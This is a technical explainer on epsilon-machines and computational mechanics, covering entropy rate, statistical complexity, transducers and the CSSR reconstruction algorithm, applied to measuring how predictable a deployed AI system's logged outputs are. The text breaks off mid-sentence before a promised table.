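# Measuring how predictable a deployed AI system is by reconstructing epsilon-machines from its outputs

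## What an epsilon-machine is and which of its numbers measures predictability

An epsilon-machine is the smallest state machine that predicts a sequence of symbols as well as the sequence's whole past allows. It is the central object of computational mechanics, a theory that physicists have developed since the late 1980s to describe processes that are partly random and partly regular. *Computational Mechanics* (Shalizi and Crutchfield, 1999) lists early applications ranging from cellular automata to a dripping tap.

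A deployed AI system's log is a sequence of answers, refusals, tool calls and errors. An epsilon-machine reconstructed from the log would give a number for how well anyone could forecast the next entry from the earlier ones, and would show how much of the past a forecaster has to track to forecast that well. Nobody appears to have published such a reconstruction for a deployed language model, so the case for the method rests on theory, on applications in other sciences and on simpler machines that researchers have fitted to the logs of AI agents.

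### From a log to a process

Suppose we sort each recorded output into one of k categories. The k categories are the alphabet, and the log becomes a string of symbols, one for each output. The history at any moment is the sequence of symbols observed so far, and a history of length L is the last L of them.

The theory is mainly about the source of the string, which it models as a process. Shalizi and Crutchfield define a process as a probability distribution over symbol sequences that run without end in both directions. Two further properties matter for anyone who has only a log. A process is stationary if its statistics do not change over time, so a given block of symbols is equally likely to start at any position. A stationary process is ergodic if one long record of it shows all the typical statistics. For example, if someone draws one of two differently biased coins from a bag and tosses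 it forever, the process is stationary but not ergodic. The probabilities never change, but a single record shows only the behaviour of the coin that was drawn. *Taxonomy of Prediction* (Jurgens and Crutchfield, 2025) restricts its definitions to processes that have both properties, and most practical work has to assume the same.

### Causal states and the machine

In one simple sequence of 0s and 1s, the symbol after a 0 is always 1, and the symbol after a 1 is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A forecaster who has seen ten thousand symbols of this sequence needs only the last one, because all histories that end in the same symbol give the same probabilities for everything that follows.

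A causal state is a set of histories of this kind, all of which give the same probabilities for the future. Two histories x and y belong to the same causal state exactly when

Pr(future | x) = Pr(future | y)

for every possible future of every length. Crutchfield (2017), in *The Origins of Computational Mechanics*, puts the idea as a rule: "Do not distinguish histories that lead to the same predictions of the future."

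The epsilon-machine consists of the causal states and the symbol-labelled transitions between them. For each pair of states i and j and each symbol s, it gives the probability that the process, when in state i, emits s and moves to state j. The sequence above has a machine with two states. The number of causal states can be infinite, even for processes with short descriptions.

Every epsilon-machine is unifilar, which means that the current state and the next symbol determine the next state. Shalizi and Crutchfield call this property "deterministic", a term from automata theory that is misleading here because the symbols themselves are random. Two histories are in the same state if they give the same probabilities for every future. They then also give the same probabilities for every future that begins with a particular symbol, so they remain in the same state as each other after that symbol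 is added to both. A forecaster who knows the state at one point in the log can therefore work out every later state from the symbols that follow, without guessing.

### Three numbers

All three of the quantities that follow rest on Shannon's entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. For a variable X that takes the value x with probability Pr(x),

H[X] = −Σ Pr(x) log₂ Pr(x).

A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and an outcome that is certain has an entropy of 0. H(L) is the entropy of blocks of L consecutive symbols.

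The entropy rate, h_μ, is the uncertainty about the next symbol that remains when the whole past is known:

h_μ = lim [H(L) − H(L−1)] as L grows.

h_μ can be computed directly from the epsilon-machine. It is the entropy of the next symbol in each causal state i, averaged over the states with weights π_i, where π_i is the long-run share of time that the process spends in state i. This shortcut depends on unifilarity.

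The statistical complexity, C_μ, is the entropy of the distribution over causal states:

C_μ = −Σ π_i log₂ π_i.

It is the average amount of memory, in bits, that best prediction needs.

The excess entropy, E, is the mutual information between the past and the future. *Regularities Unseen, Randomness Observed* (Crutchfield and Feldman, 2001) shows that E also equals the limit of H(L) − L h_μ as L grows, so it can be computed from block statistics without a machine. E cannot exceed C_μ, because the causal state contains all the information the past has about the future, and the information two variables share cannot exceed the entropy of either. E equals C_μ only when the entire future determines the present causal state. Jurgens and Crutchfield call the difference C_μ − E the crypticity of the process.

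### Why no other set of states does better

Anyone who forecasts from the past in effect sorts histories into groups and makes one forecast per group. For example, someone who looks only at the last three symbols uses one group for each possible three-symbol ending. Shalizi and Crutchfield prove three results about the causal states by comparing them with every possible grouping.

No grouping of histories predicts the next symbol, or any number of future symbols, better than the causal states do. A history determines which group it belongs to, so predictions from the group alone can't be better than predictions from the full history. The causal state predicts as well as the full history because, by definition, all the histories in it give the same probabilities for future symbols.

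The causal states are also minimal, meaning that no grouping of histories that predicts equally well has a lower entropy. Suppose another grouping puts histories from two different causal states into one group. Its forecast for that group is then a blend of two different distributions. A blend has higher entropy than the average entropy of the distributions in it, so this grouping predicts worse. A grouping that predicts equally well must therefore keep each of its groups inside a single causal state. It can differ from the causal states only by splitting them, and splitting never lowers the entropy.

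Uniqueness follows from the same argument. If another grouping predicts equally well and has the same entropy as the causal states, then it has not split any causal state, and the two groupings differ only in the names of their groups (and perhaps in histories that have probability zero). This is why C_μ is a property of the process. Without minimality, a modeller could raise C_μ by adding redundant states.

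Shalizi and Crutchfield list six assumptions behind these proofs:

- The forecaster knows the exact probability of every block of every length.
- The process takes discrete values.
- Time is discrete.
- The process is a pure time series, without spatial extent.
- The process is stationary.
- Forecasts use only the process's own past and no outside source of information.

Coding each output in an AI system's log as a symbol, and keeping the symbols in order, meets the assumptions that the process is discrete and has no spatial extent. The remaining assumptions are harder to meet. A finite log yields only estimates of the probabilities, the provider may update the model partway through the record, and the users' prompts are an outside source of information that affects what the system does next. Someone who can read the prompts might forecast the outputs better than h_μ for the outputs alone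 would allow.

### Four processes worked by hand

A fair coin is the simplest case. Every history gives the same forecast, so there is only one causal state. C_μ is 0 because the process is always in that state. The next symbol is as uncertain as a binary symbol can be, so h_μ is 1 bit. E is 0 because past flips give no information about future ones.

Strict alternation (0, 1, 0, 1 and so on) has two causal states, one for histories that end in 0 and one for histories that end in 1. The next symbol is certain in both states, so h_μ is 0. C_μ is 1 bit because the process spends half its time in each state. E is also 1 bit, because the last symbol determines the whole future.

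The sequence with no two 0s in a row, described earlier, is the Golden Mean process. Its name comes from the golden ratio, which governs how fast the number of permitted strings grows with their length. Let A be the state after a 1 and B the state after a 0. From A the process emits 0 or 1 with equal probability, and from B it always emits 1. It enters B only when it emits a 0 from A, which happens on half of its visits to A, so B takes up half as much time as A. The shares are 2/3 for A and 1/3 for B. The rest is arithmetic:

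h_μ = 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 0 = 0.667 bits

C_μ = −(2/3) log₂(2/3) − (1/3) log₂(1/3) = 0.918 bits

E depends on how well someone could infer the present state from future symbols. If the next symbol is 0, the state is A. If it is 1, A and B are equally likely, and later symbols can't distinguish them because a 1 leads to A from either state. The next symbol is 1 two-thirds of the time, so the one bit of uncertainty in those cases averages to 0.667 bits overall. E is therefore 0.918 − 0.667 ≈ 0.252 bits.

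In the Even process, 1s come only in blocks of even length. State A now means that the number of 1s since the last 0 is even (zero counts as even), and state B means that it is odd. In state A the process emits 0 or 1 with equal probability, and in state B it always emits 1, which completes the pair. The process again spends 2/3 of its time in A and 1/3 in B, so h_μ and C_μ have the same values as in the Golden Mean process.

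E, by contrast, equals C_μ, at 0.918 bits, because the future outputs always determine the present state. The number of 1s before the next 0 is even if the state is A and odd if it is B. Crutchfield and Feldman report 0.902 bits for this process, slightly below the exact value; estimates of E from blocks of finite length can only approach it from below.

| Process | Causal states | h_μ (bits per symbol) | C_μ (bits) | E (bits) |
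|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Strict alternation | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Golden Mean | 2 | 0.667 | 0.918 | 0.252 |
| Even | 2 | 0.667 | 0.918 | 0.918 |

The difference in E reflects how quickly a forecaster's uncertainty falls as it sees more previous symbols. Both the Golden Mean and the Even process produce twice as many 1s as 0s, and a forecaster who knows only these frequencies faces 0.918 bits of uncertainty per symbol. In the Golden Mean process, seeing the previous symbol reduces this to 0.667, and looking further back gains nothing. In the Even process, seeing one previous symbol reduces it only to 0.874, and seeing two reduces it to 0.792. According to Crutchfield and Feldman's fit, the excess over 0.667 then shrinks by about 30% with each further symbol. It never reaches zero, because a run of 1s can be longer than any fixed window, and a forecaster who cannot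 see where the run began cannot tell whether the count is odd or even. E is the sum of all these excesses. A short window therefore makes the Even process look more random than it is. Crutchfield and Feldman argue more generally that an observer who misses a regularity will count it as randomness.

### Unpredictable, or only costly to predict

Of the three numbers, only h_μ measures unpredictability. C_μ measures how much memory prediction requires. A process can be high on either and low on the other, so a high C_μ does not mean that a system is unpredictable.

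In *Some comments on computational mechanics, complexity measures, and all that*, Grassberger (2017) distinguishes how well a sequence can be forecast from how difficult the best forecast is. Random bits can't be forecast, but the best forecast of them takes no effort because it is only a guess. Crutchfield and Feldman study the opposite case, a sequence that repeats one block of 16 symbols forever. Its C_μ is 4 bits, far higher than any in the table, and its h_μ is 0. C_μ therefore doesn't measure unpredictability, since ranking by it would make this perfectly regular sequence the least predictable and the fair coin the most predictable.

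h_μ also doesn't measure structure. Crutchfield and Feldman give a third process with an h_μ of 0.667. It repeatedly produces two fair tosses, then a symbol that is 1 if the tosses differed and 0 if they matched, so two of every three symbols are random. The machine has five states: one before the first toss, two after it (one for each result), and two after the second toss (match or mismatch). The entropy of these states, C_μ, is 2.25 bits, well over twice that of the Golden Mean process, although h_μ is the same. E equals C_μ here. Grassberger gives it as 2.2516 bits, correcting the 2 bits that Crutchfield and Feldman had reported.

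The minimality theorem concerns forecasts of every length, so aesimpler grouping may suffice for forecasting only the next symbol. In three of the five-state process's states, the next symbol is a fair toss, and merging them would leave the forecast of that symbol equally good. But the merged state would not record the result of the first toss, which a forecaster needs to work out the third symbol. The larger machine is usually the right one for following a log step by step.

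Shalizi and Crutchfield prove that the entropy rate h_μ is at most C_μ bits below the entropy of a single symbol. Knowing the past therefore reduces uncertainty about the next symbol by at most C_μ bits, compared with knowing only the symbol frequencies. If C_μ is close to 0, the history adds almost nothing to a forecast based on those frequencies. The bound can be loose. In the Golden Mean process, C_μ is 0.918 bits, but knowing the past reduces uncertainty by only 0.252 bits per symbol.

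The scale of h_μ depends on the number of categories in the alphabet, k, because its largest possible value is log₂ k. An h_μ of 0.667 is moderately high for two categories, where the maximum is 1, but low for sixteen, where the maximum is 4.

Suppose a forecaster gives a probability to each possible next symbol and receives a penalty of −log₂ p, where p is the probability given to the symbol that then appears. The entropy rate h_μ is the lowest average penalty possible over a long run, and a forecaster who knows the epsilon-machine and its current state achieves it. This is different from the rate of wrong guesses. In the Golden Mean process, someone who always guesses 1 is right two-thirds of the time. Someone who tracks the state is right half the time in A and always in B, which also averages to two-thirds. Tracking the state doesn't produce more correct guesses, but it does show which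 guesses are certain. For many purposes, this makes the forecast more useful than its hit rate suggests. Anyone who needs the hit rate can also compute it from the machine.

### Origin of the idea

The physicist Peter Grassberger introduced the measure in 1986 as the entropy over the nodes of the smallest graph that forecasts a process. He first called it "true measure complexity" and later "forecasting complexity". James Crutchfield and Karl Young's *Inferring Statistical Complexity* (1989) supplied the names now in use. According to Grassberger, the epsilon originally stood for the mesh size of a grid laid over continuous measurements, but it no longer stands for anything. By his own account, Crutchfield reached the same object by a different route. Physicists had learned around 1980 to reconstruct the geometry of chaotic systems from measured time series, and then tried to extract equations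 of motion from the data. That failed badly when the modeller picked the wrong family of equations, so Crutchfield looked to automata theory for a representation that did not depend on such a choice.

Grassberger and Crutchfield have argued publicly over who deserves the credit. In a one-page *Comment on "Inferring Statistical Complexity"* (2017), Grassberger claims priority for both C_μ and the machines, and adds that inferring the measure from measured data remains an unsolved problem. In his longer paper, he recalls explaining the measure to Crutchfield in detail at a workshop in 1987. Crutchfield replied that the criticisms were misguided and that later methods had superseded the early papers. Grassberger answered in 2018 that Crutchfield had refuted none of his points. Shalizi's overview, *Methods and Techniques of Complex Systems Science*, credits Grassberger with the notion, and Crutchfield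 and Young with an effective procedure for finding the states. Grassberger disputes that division too, saying that his early papers already contained exact formulas and numerical values.

Part of the dispute is about the theorems. Grassberger points out that neither the 1986 nor the 1989 paper proved that the smallest graph also has the lowest entropy, and in 2017 he still knew of no general proof. Shalizi and Crutchfield's minimality theorem is meant to be one, but Grassberger objects that causal states do not always divide the histories into separate sets, as their proofs assume. His counterexamples are certain machines with infinitely many states, and the provisional states that a forecaster passes through before it can tell from the record which state the process is in. He thinks the proofs could probably be repaired easily. The dispute does not affect the four processes in the table,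 where every long history, apart from a set with probability zero, belongs to exactly one state.

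## Choosing what to record: symbols, steps and inputs

An epsilon-machine describes a string of symbols, so the analyst must first decide how to turn a system's behaviour into symbols. Barnett and Crutchfield (2014), in *Computational Mechanics of Input-Output Processes*, point out that a model built from measurements captures the system and the measuring device together. For an AI system's log, the measuring device is the rule that sorts outputs into categories. Suppose a system always complies with requests, but the classifier that labels its answers randomly mistakes one in ten for a refusal. The system is perfectly predictable, but the string of labels has an entropy rate of 0.469 bits per label, all of which comes from the classifier's errors.

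The size of a step also matters, because h_μ is measured in bits per symbol. If we record the Golden Mean process two symbols at a time, h_μ doubles from 0.667 to 1.333, although the process is the same. If we record only every second symbol of a strictly alternating sequence, C_μ falls from 1 bit to 0, because the record repeats a single symbol. A log that stores an agent's status once a minute may contain long runs of "idle", which lower h_μ, while a log with one entry per action leaves them out.

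### Tokens, tool calls, refusals and outcomes

A language model writes its text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Tokens are unsuitable as symbols here because they allow far too many histories to observe. If the vocabulary has V tokens and the model can read the last K tokens (its context length), there are up to V^K histories, and each may give a different forecast. With a vocabulary of 100,000 and a context of only 1,000 tokens, there are up to 10^5000 histories. Even the last three tokens allow 10^15 combinations, and a log of a billion tokens contains at most one in a million of these.

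Most combinations of tokens are gibberish that no model would write, and many of the rest may belong to the same causal state. But we can only tell from a log that two histories give the same forecasts if both occur in it many times. Anyone who can see the model's token probabilities doesn't need a reconstruction at the token level, because they can average the entropy of those probabilities directly.

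Larger units make the numbers manageable. With six categories and histories of length 5, there are 7,776 possible histories.

Tool calls are an agent's requests to run a program, search the web or edit a file. They suit the method because one session can contain hundreds of them and their order matters. Researchers who have fitted simpler automata to agents' logs used activity categories at roughly this level of detail. The tool's name is a ready-made category, but it is crude, since a tool called "delete" might remove either a temporary file or a customer database.

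Recording each reply as a refusal or a compliance gives an alphabet of two symbols and requires little data for each history. But whether a system refuses depends mostly on what the user has just asked, which a record of replies leaves out.

The outcome of a whole task (such as success, failure or abandonment) is closest to what a customer cares about, but each task yields only one symbol. If the system carries nothing over from one task to the next, the epsilon-machine will probably have a single state, and its h_μ will add no information to a table of success rates.

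### How sorting hides memory, lengthens it or invents it

Suppose a system alternates strictly between formal and informal answers, and each answer is right or wrong with equal probability. If the log has four categories, one for each combination, the machine has two states, C_μ is 1 bit, and h_μ is 1 bit out of a possible 2. If the log records only "right" or "wrong", the record looks like a series of fair coin flips, so C_μ is 0 and h_μ is 1 bit out of a possible 1. The system that was half predictable with four categories looks entirely random with two, because the log no longer shows the alternation.

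Merging categories can also make the best forecast depend on symbols further back. Suppose an agent either answers the user or opens a file, with equal probability, and always closes a file immediately after opening it. With separate symbols for answering, opening and closing, the last symbol is enough for the best forecast. If the log records both opening and closing as "file operation", the result is the Even process, for which no fixed number of past symbols is always enough. h_μ, C_μ and E are the same for both records, but an estimate of h_μ from short histories will be correct for the detailed record and too high for the merged one.

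Shalizi and Moore describe the same effect in physics in *What Is a Macrostate?*. A process is Markovian if, once its present value is known, its past doesn't help predict its future. Coarse observations of a Markovian process may not be Markovian themselves, so Shalizi and Moore propose refining the observations until they are. For a log, this means splitting "file operation" again. Each split multiplies the number of possible histories, so this requires more data.

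Relabeling symbols one at a time can't add memory to a record that has none, but comparing outputs with one another can. Suppose the lengths of successive answers are drawn independently from the same distribution and are never equal, and the log records whether each answer is longer or shorter than the one before. Two lengths are in rising order with probability 1/2, and three with probability 1/6. An entry is therefore "longer" half the time overall but only a third of the time after another "longer", so the log has memory even though the system has none.

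Garrone (2025), in *Characterizing Agent-Based Model Dynamics via ε-Machines and Kolmogorov-Style Complexity*, warns of both hidden and fabricated dependencies. Garrone reconstructed machines from a simulation of caregivers and the elderly people they look after. Data pooled over all pairs and sorted into coarse categories looked memoryless. Machines for individual pairs showed some memory, particularly for a measure of walkability that Garrone coded by the rank order of its values. Because both the coding and the pooling changed, the comparison can't show which of them matters. Rank-order codes can also create memory in pure noise if neighbouring windows overlap, because the windows then share values, as they do for the answer lengths.

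An analyst can also keep the detailed record and forecast only the coarse categories. *Software in the natural world* (Rosas, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) defines a machine for this, the υ-machine (upsilon-machine), which groups detailed histories by the forecasts they give for the coarse categories. If it forecasts better than the epsilon-machine built from the coarse categories alone, sorting the outputs into those categories has discarded useful information. For the agent that opens and closes files, the υ-machine needs only the last detailed symbol. For the system that alternates in tone, it has one state, because tone doesn't help forecast whether the next answer will be right.

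### Choosing categories by the decisions that depend on them

Losing the tone matters only to someone who would act on it. Brodu (2011), in *Reconstruction of Epsilon-Machines in Predictive Frameworks and Decisional States*, turns this idea into a definition. Let U(y, z) be the pay-off from acting on forecast y when z is what happens. After history x, the expected pay-off of acting on y is

U(y | x) = Σ U(y, z) Pr(z | x), summed over the possible outcomes z.

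Two histories belong to the same decisional state if the same forecasts maximise this expected pay-off and the maximum is the same for both.

Brodu gives the example of someone deciding whether to set up equipment outdoors. Setting it up has a utility of 1 if the sun shines and −2 if it rains. Not setting it up has a utility of 0 if it rains and −1 if the sun shines. If the probability of sun is p, the average utility is 3p − 2 for setting up and −p for not setting up, so setting up is the better choice when p is above one half.

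A history with p = 0.9 and a history with p = 0.8 lead to the same action, but their expected pay-offs are 0.7 and 0.4, so they are in different decisional states. Brodu also defines a looser grouping, the iso-prediction states, which ignores the size of the pay-off and would put these two histories together. That grouping is enough for an overseer who only has to know whether to step in, but one who also has to budget for losses needs the decisional states.

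All histories in a causal state give the same probabilities for future outputs, and therefore the same best forecasts and expected pay-off. Decisional states can therefore merge causal states but never split them, so their entropy is at most C_μ. For the system that alternates in tone, if the pay-off depends only on whether answers are right, the two causal states merge into one decisional state and the log can omit tone. If someone has to send every informal answer to an editor, the pay-off also depends on tone, and the log has to include it.

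This suggests choosing categories by stating the pay-off, starting with more categories than seem necessary, and merging those whose difference never affects a decision. Merging saves less than it appears to, because the decisional states are built from causal states, which the analyst must first estimate from the finer record.

Brodu notes two limits. The sequence of decisional states is not generally Markovian, so it can't replace the full machine. The theory also assumes that decisions don't alter the system, which is true of the weather but not of a patient who receives a drug. It also isn't true of an AI agent whose overseer blocks some of its tool calls, because the agent will react to the block. The overseer's actions are then inputs to the system.

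### Systems that respond to inputs

Barnett and Crutchfield extend the theory to systems that respond to users or other outside influences. Their epsilon-transducer is the counterpart of the epsilon-machine for a system that turns inputs into outputs. Its histories contain past inputs as well as past outputs. Two histories x and y belong to the same causal state exactly when

Pr(future outputs | future inputs, x) = Pr(future outputs | future inputs, y)

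for every possible sequence of future inputs. For each pair of states i and j, each input a and each output b, the transducer gives the probability that the system, when in state i and given a, produces b and moves to j. The current state, the input and the output together determine the next state. Barnett and Crutchfield prove that these causal states predict as well as the full history, and that they are minimal and unique, as in the theory without inputs.

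The definition assumes that a system can't respond to inputs it has not yet received. *From monoliths to modules* (Boyd, Nowak and colleagues, 2025) proves that a transducer can describe any system that meets this condition, though the transducer may need unlimited memory.

The simplest transducer is an echo, a system that repeats each input. If the inputs are random bits, the output stream is a series of fair coin flips, with an h_μ of 1 bit. But anyone who sees the input knows the output. The transducer has one state and no randomness, and all the uncertainty in the output stream comes from the user.

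The measure of predictability for a system with inputs is therefore a conditional entropy rate, the uncertainty about the next output given the current input and all earlier inputs and outputs. It equals the output's entropy averaged over all combinations of state and input, weighted by how often each occurs. It is 0 for the echo and 1 bit for a system that ignores its input and tosses a fair coin. The two output streams have identical statistics, so no analysis of outputs alone can tell these systems apart.

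The log should include earlier inputs as well as the current one. Barnett and Crutchfield's Delay Channel, for example, repeats the previous input, so its output is fully predictable from that input but looks random to someone who sees only the current one.

Inputs can also make a system look more predictable than it is. In the Z Channel, another of Barnett and Crutchfield's examples, an input of 0 always produces 0, and an input of 1 produces a fair coin toss. Here 0 could stand for a routine request and 1 for an unusual one. If users send only routine requests, the outputs never vary and h_μ is 0.

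| System | Inputs | h_μ of outputs alone (bits) | Conditional entropy rate (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Echo | fair coin | 1 | 0 |
| Coin that ignores its input | fair coin | 1 | 1 |
| Delay Channel | fair coin | 1 | 0 |
| Z Channel | always 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Z Channel | fair coin | 0.811 | 0.5 |
| Z Channel | always 1 | 1 | 1 |

Recording the inputs solves the echo problem but not the Z Channel problem. If nobody sends an unusual request, the log contains no evidence about how the system would respond to one. Even a correct conditional entropy rate holds only for the mix of inputs that produced it, so an operator who reports one should give it separately for each kind of input.

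Statistical complexity depends on the inputs in the same way. One of Barnett and Crutchfield's transducers outputs 1 only if the current input and the previous one are both 0. Its complexity is 0 bits if the input is always 1, and 1 bit if the inputs are fair coin flips. *How Quantum Agents Can Change Which Strategies Are More Complex* (2025) defines the complexity of an agent's strategy relative to its input process for this reason. Barnett and Crutchfield obtain a single number by taking the highest complexity that any input process can produce. Doing the same for the conditional entropy rate would give 1 bit for the Z Channel. Finding such a maximum requires someone to choose the inputs and test the system, because ordinary users may never supply the inputs that produce it.

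### Separating the system from its surroundings

In a conversation the inputs are not independent of the outputs, since users react to what the system has told them. The uncertainty about each exchange still divides into two parts:

H[input, output | past] = H[input | past] + H[output | input, past].

The first term on the right measures how unpredictable the users are, and the second is the system's conditional entropy rate. When the inputs are random bits, the equation becomes 1 = 1 + 0 for the echo and 2 = 1 + 1 for the coin that ignores its input.

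In *Beliefs in feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) prove the stronger result that any joint record of two streams can be described as two transducers in a loop, each taking the other's outputs as its inputs. An analyst can therefore always divide such a record into an "agent" and its "surroundings", so being able to do this is no evidence that the system is built that way inside. The same record may also allow several such divisions.

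In *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems*, Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues (2026) clarify what a log of such a loop can support by distinguishing three models. The agent model predicts actions under every possible sequence of observations, and the environment model predicts observations under every possible sequence of actions. The joint model is an ordinary epsilon-machine for the action-observation pairs that actually occur.

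A model of an environment that covers every sequence of actions can be much larger than a joint model of the environment and one particular agent. In one example, the environment contains a hidden bit. One action replaces the bit with a fair coin toss, a second action leaves it alone, and after either action the agent gets a noisy reading of it. Each time the agent leaves the bit alone, the new reading adds evidence about its value, so a model that covers every sequence of actions needs infinitely many states. But the agent in the example never leaves the bit alone more than twice in a row, and the joint model has only five states.

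A log gives direct evidence only for the joint model. Baltieri and colleagues prove that the joint model also determines a restricted model of the environment, which covers only the actions the agent might take, and a restricted model of the agent, which covers only the inputs the environment might produce. One can therefore derive from a log of conversations how the system behaves under the prompts its users tend to send. A small machine for that behaviour doesn't imply that the system would be simple or predictable under other prompts.

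Leaving one side out of the record can make forecasting harder as well as less accurate. Ehrlich and colleagues studied pairs of simulated agents and counted how many numbers an ideal forecaster has to track. If the record includes both agents' actions, the forecaster can keep separate beliefs about each agent and needs only 8 numbers. If it omits either agent's actions, those beliefs become entangled and the forecaster needs about 22. They found the same tendency when they trained small transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, on these records. Transformers that saw only one agent needed 27 dimensions on average to hold most of their internal representation, compared with 16 for those that saw both. A system logged without its prompts may therefore appear to have a long and complicated memory when the complication comes from the missing half of the conversation.

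Prompts are text, so someone has to sort them into categories too. If a system simply repeats its input but the log records only each input's topic, the variation within a topic looks like randomness in the system. With exact probabilities, coarser input categories can raise the conditional entropy rate but never lower it, so the result is an upper bound on the system's own unpredictability under those inputs. *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (2026) gives a condition for merging inputs, outputs and states together without distortion. The merged transducer must give the same joint probabilities for the next state and output as the detailed one does after relabelling.

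### What the log has to contain

The inputs include users' prompts, the operator's standing instructions, tool results, retrieved documents, interventions by an overseer, and anything else that reached the system from outside. The record must show where each input falls in the order of events. The original text of inputs and outputs is worth keeping alongside the categories, because without it nobody can test a different sorting later.

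Many systems start each session with no record of earlier ones. If an analyst joins sessions end to end without marking the boundaries, the reconstruction will count the step from the last output of one session to the first output of the next as a transition the system made.

Each entry has to include the model version, because the theory assumes a stationary source and a provider may replace the model without changing its public name.

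Sampling settings control how the system picks a token from the model's probabilities, and they can change h_μ even when the model stays the same. The main setting is temperature, and lowering it shifts probability towards the most likely tokens. For example, if a model gives two possible tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 at a temperature of 1, the entropy of the choice is 0.469 bits. At a temperature of 0.5, the odds rise from 9:1 to 81:1, and the entropy falls to 0.095 bits.

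## Reconstructing the machine from the record

Once the log is a string of symbols, the analyst has to work out which histories belong to the same causal state. Two histories belong to the same state if every possible future, however long, is equally likely after either one. A finite record contains too few examples of any long future to check this directly. *An Algorithm for Pattern Discovery in Time Series* (Shalizi, Shalizi and Crutchfield, 2002) presents a method called Causal-State Splitting Reconstruction (CSSR), which compares only forecasts of the next symbol. CSSR starts with a single state, which assumes that the past doesn't help predict the next symbol, and adds states only when a statistical test finds evidence for them.

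### Why the next symbol is enough

Suppose that every state of a machine gives the right probabilities for the next symbol, and that the machine is unifilar, so the current state and the next symbol fix the next state. The machine then gives the right probabilities for futures of any length. In the Golden Mean machine, for example, A is the state after a 1 and B the state after a 0. From A, the probability that the next two symbols are 0 and then 1 is

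Pr(01 | A) = Pr(0 | A) × Pr(1 | B) = 1/2 × 1 = 1/2.

The second factor comes from B because a 0 always leads from A to B. For a third symbol, the forecaster moves to the next state and multiplies by that symbol's probability there. Shalizi and colleagues prove the general result by induction on the length of the future. The causal states are unifilar and predict the next symbol, and no smaller set of states does both, so it is enough to look for the smallest set that does.

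Neither property is sufficient alone. A single state that contains all histories is unifilar, but it forecasts only the symbol frequencies. In the earlier five-state process, merging the three states that emit a fair toss doesn't worsen forecasts of the next symbol, but the merged group is not unifilar, because a 0 can lead from it back to itself or to either of the other two states. Splitting the group until each symbol leads from any given state to only one state recovers all five states.

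### The procedure

The analyst chooses L, the length of the longest history to consider, and α, the significance level of the test. CSSR then follows these steps:

1. Put all histories in one state, whose forecast is the overall frequency of each symbol.
2. Extend each history by one symbol further into the past, so that the history 1 becomes 01 and 11. Count how often each symbol comes next after each longer history.
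3. Compare these counts with the forecast of the state that holds the shorter history. If the difference is not significant, put the longer history in that state too.
4. If the difference is significant, look for another state whose forecast matches, and put the longer history there. If several match, choose the closest. Create a new state only if none does.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the histories are L symbols long.
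6. Remove the transient states, which the process never re-enters once it has left them.
7. Check that all histories in a state lead to the same next state when the same symbol follows. If they don't, split the state so that they do, then check every state again, because the split may have changed where other states lead. Remove any new transient states.

Step 7 always comes to an end, because at worst every history gets a state of its own.

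### A worked example

Suppose we have 3,000 steps of the Golden Mean process, in which a 0 never follows a 0. After a 1, the next symbol is 0 in 1,000 cases and 1 in the other 1,000. After a 0, it is 1 in all 1,000 cases.

CSSR starts with one state that forecasts a 1 with probability 2/3. If the last symbol made no difference, the same forecast would hold after both symbols. We would then expect about 667 zeros and 1,333 ones after a 1, and 333 zeros and 667 ones after a 0. Each of the four observed counts differs from its expected value by 333. The χ² (chi-squared) statistic adds up the squared differences, each divided by the expected count:

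χ² = Σ (observed − expected)² / expected = 167 + 83 + 333 + 167 = 750.

At a significance level of 0.01, anything above 6.63 counts as a real difference, so the state splits. (CSSR itself compares each history with the state it came from, but comparing the two histories with each other is simpler and leads to the same result.)

With two symbols of history, 1 extends to 01 and 11, which each occur 1,000 times. Suppose the next symbol is 0 490 times after 01 and 510 times after 11. The statistic is now only 0.8, so the two histories stay in the same state. The history 0 extends only to 10, because 00 never occurs, so 10 gives the same forecast as 0.

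State A now contains 1, 01 and 11, and state B contains 0 and 10. Every history in A leads to B on a 0 and back to A on a 1, and B always leads to A, so the machine is already unifilar. The process spends 2,000 of its 3,000 steps in A and 1,000 in B, so h_μ is 0.667 bits and C_μ is 0.918 bits. These match the exact values because the example uses ideal counts, whereas estimates from a real record would scatter around them.

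### How short histories can capture unlimited memory

The Even process, in which 1s come only in blocks of even length, is a harder test because no fixed number of past symbols is always enough to forecast it. Shalizi and colleagues simulated 10,000 steps of it and ran CSSR with L = 3 and α = 0.01. Overall, 66.9% of the symbols were 1s, and the table shows how this share varied with the preceding symbols.

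| History | Occurrences | Share of next symbols that were 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,309 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 6,690 | 0.752 |
| 00 | 1,654 | 0.495 |
| 10 | 1,655 | 0.506 |
| 01 | 1,655 | 1.000 |
| 11 | 5,032 | 0.671 |
| 011 | 1,655 | 0.508 |
| 111 | 3,378 | 0.751 |

The share of 1s after a 0 and the share after a 1 both differ from the overall share of 66.9%, so the histories 0 and 1 each get a new state. Among the two-symbol histories, 01 needs another new state because a 1 always follows it. The share after 11 is so close to the overall share that 11 joins the original state. Among the three-symbol histories, 011 joins the state that contains 0, and 111 joins the state that contains 1.

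Two of the four resulting states contain only histories of all 1s. They describe a forecaster who has not yet seen a 0 and so can't tell whether the count of 1s is odd or even. Once a 0 appears, the forecaster never needs these states again, so CSSR removes them as transient. The two states that remain are correct: one contains 0, 00, 10 and 011, after which the count is even, and the other contains 01 and its extensions, after which it is odd. The estimated probabilities give an h_μ of 0.665 bits and a C_μ of 0.920 bits, against true values of 0.667 and 0.918.

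A forecaster with this machine can always track whether a run of 1s is odd or even in length, however long it gets, because each new 1 moves the machine from one state to the other. CSSR uses short histories to identify the states, but afterwards the current state can carry information from any distance back.

### Choosing L and α

If L is too small, CSSR can return a plausible machine that is wrong. With only one symbol of history, the Even process has two apparent states. After a 0, the next symbol is a fair toss. After a 1, it is 1 three-quarters of the time, which gives an entropy of 0.811 bits. The apparent entropy rate is

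h_μ = 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 0.811 = 0.874 bits,

almost a third above the true value. Yet the number of states and C_μ happen to be right, so neither would alert the analyst. The machine also allows a single 1 between two 0s, which never happens. For the earlier agent that always closes a file after opening it, this would mean predicting that the agent sometimes leaves a file open and answers the user.

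With exact probabilities, the results for the Even process change with L as follows:

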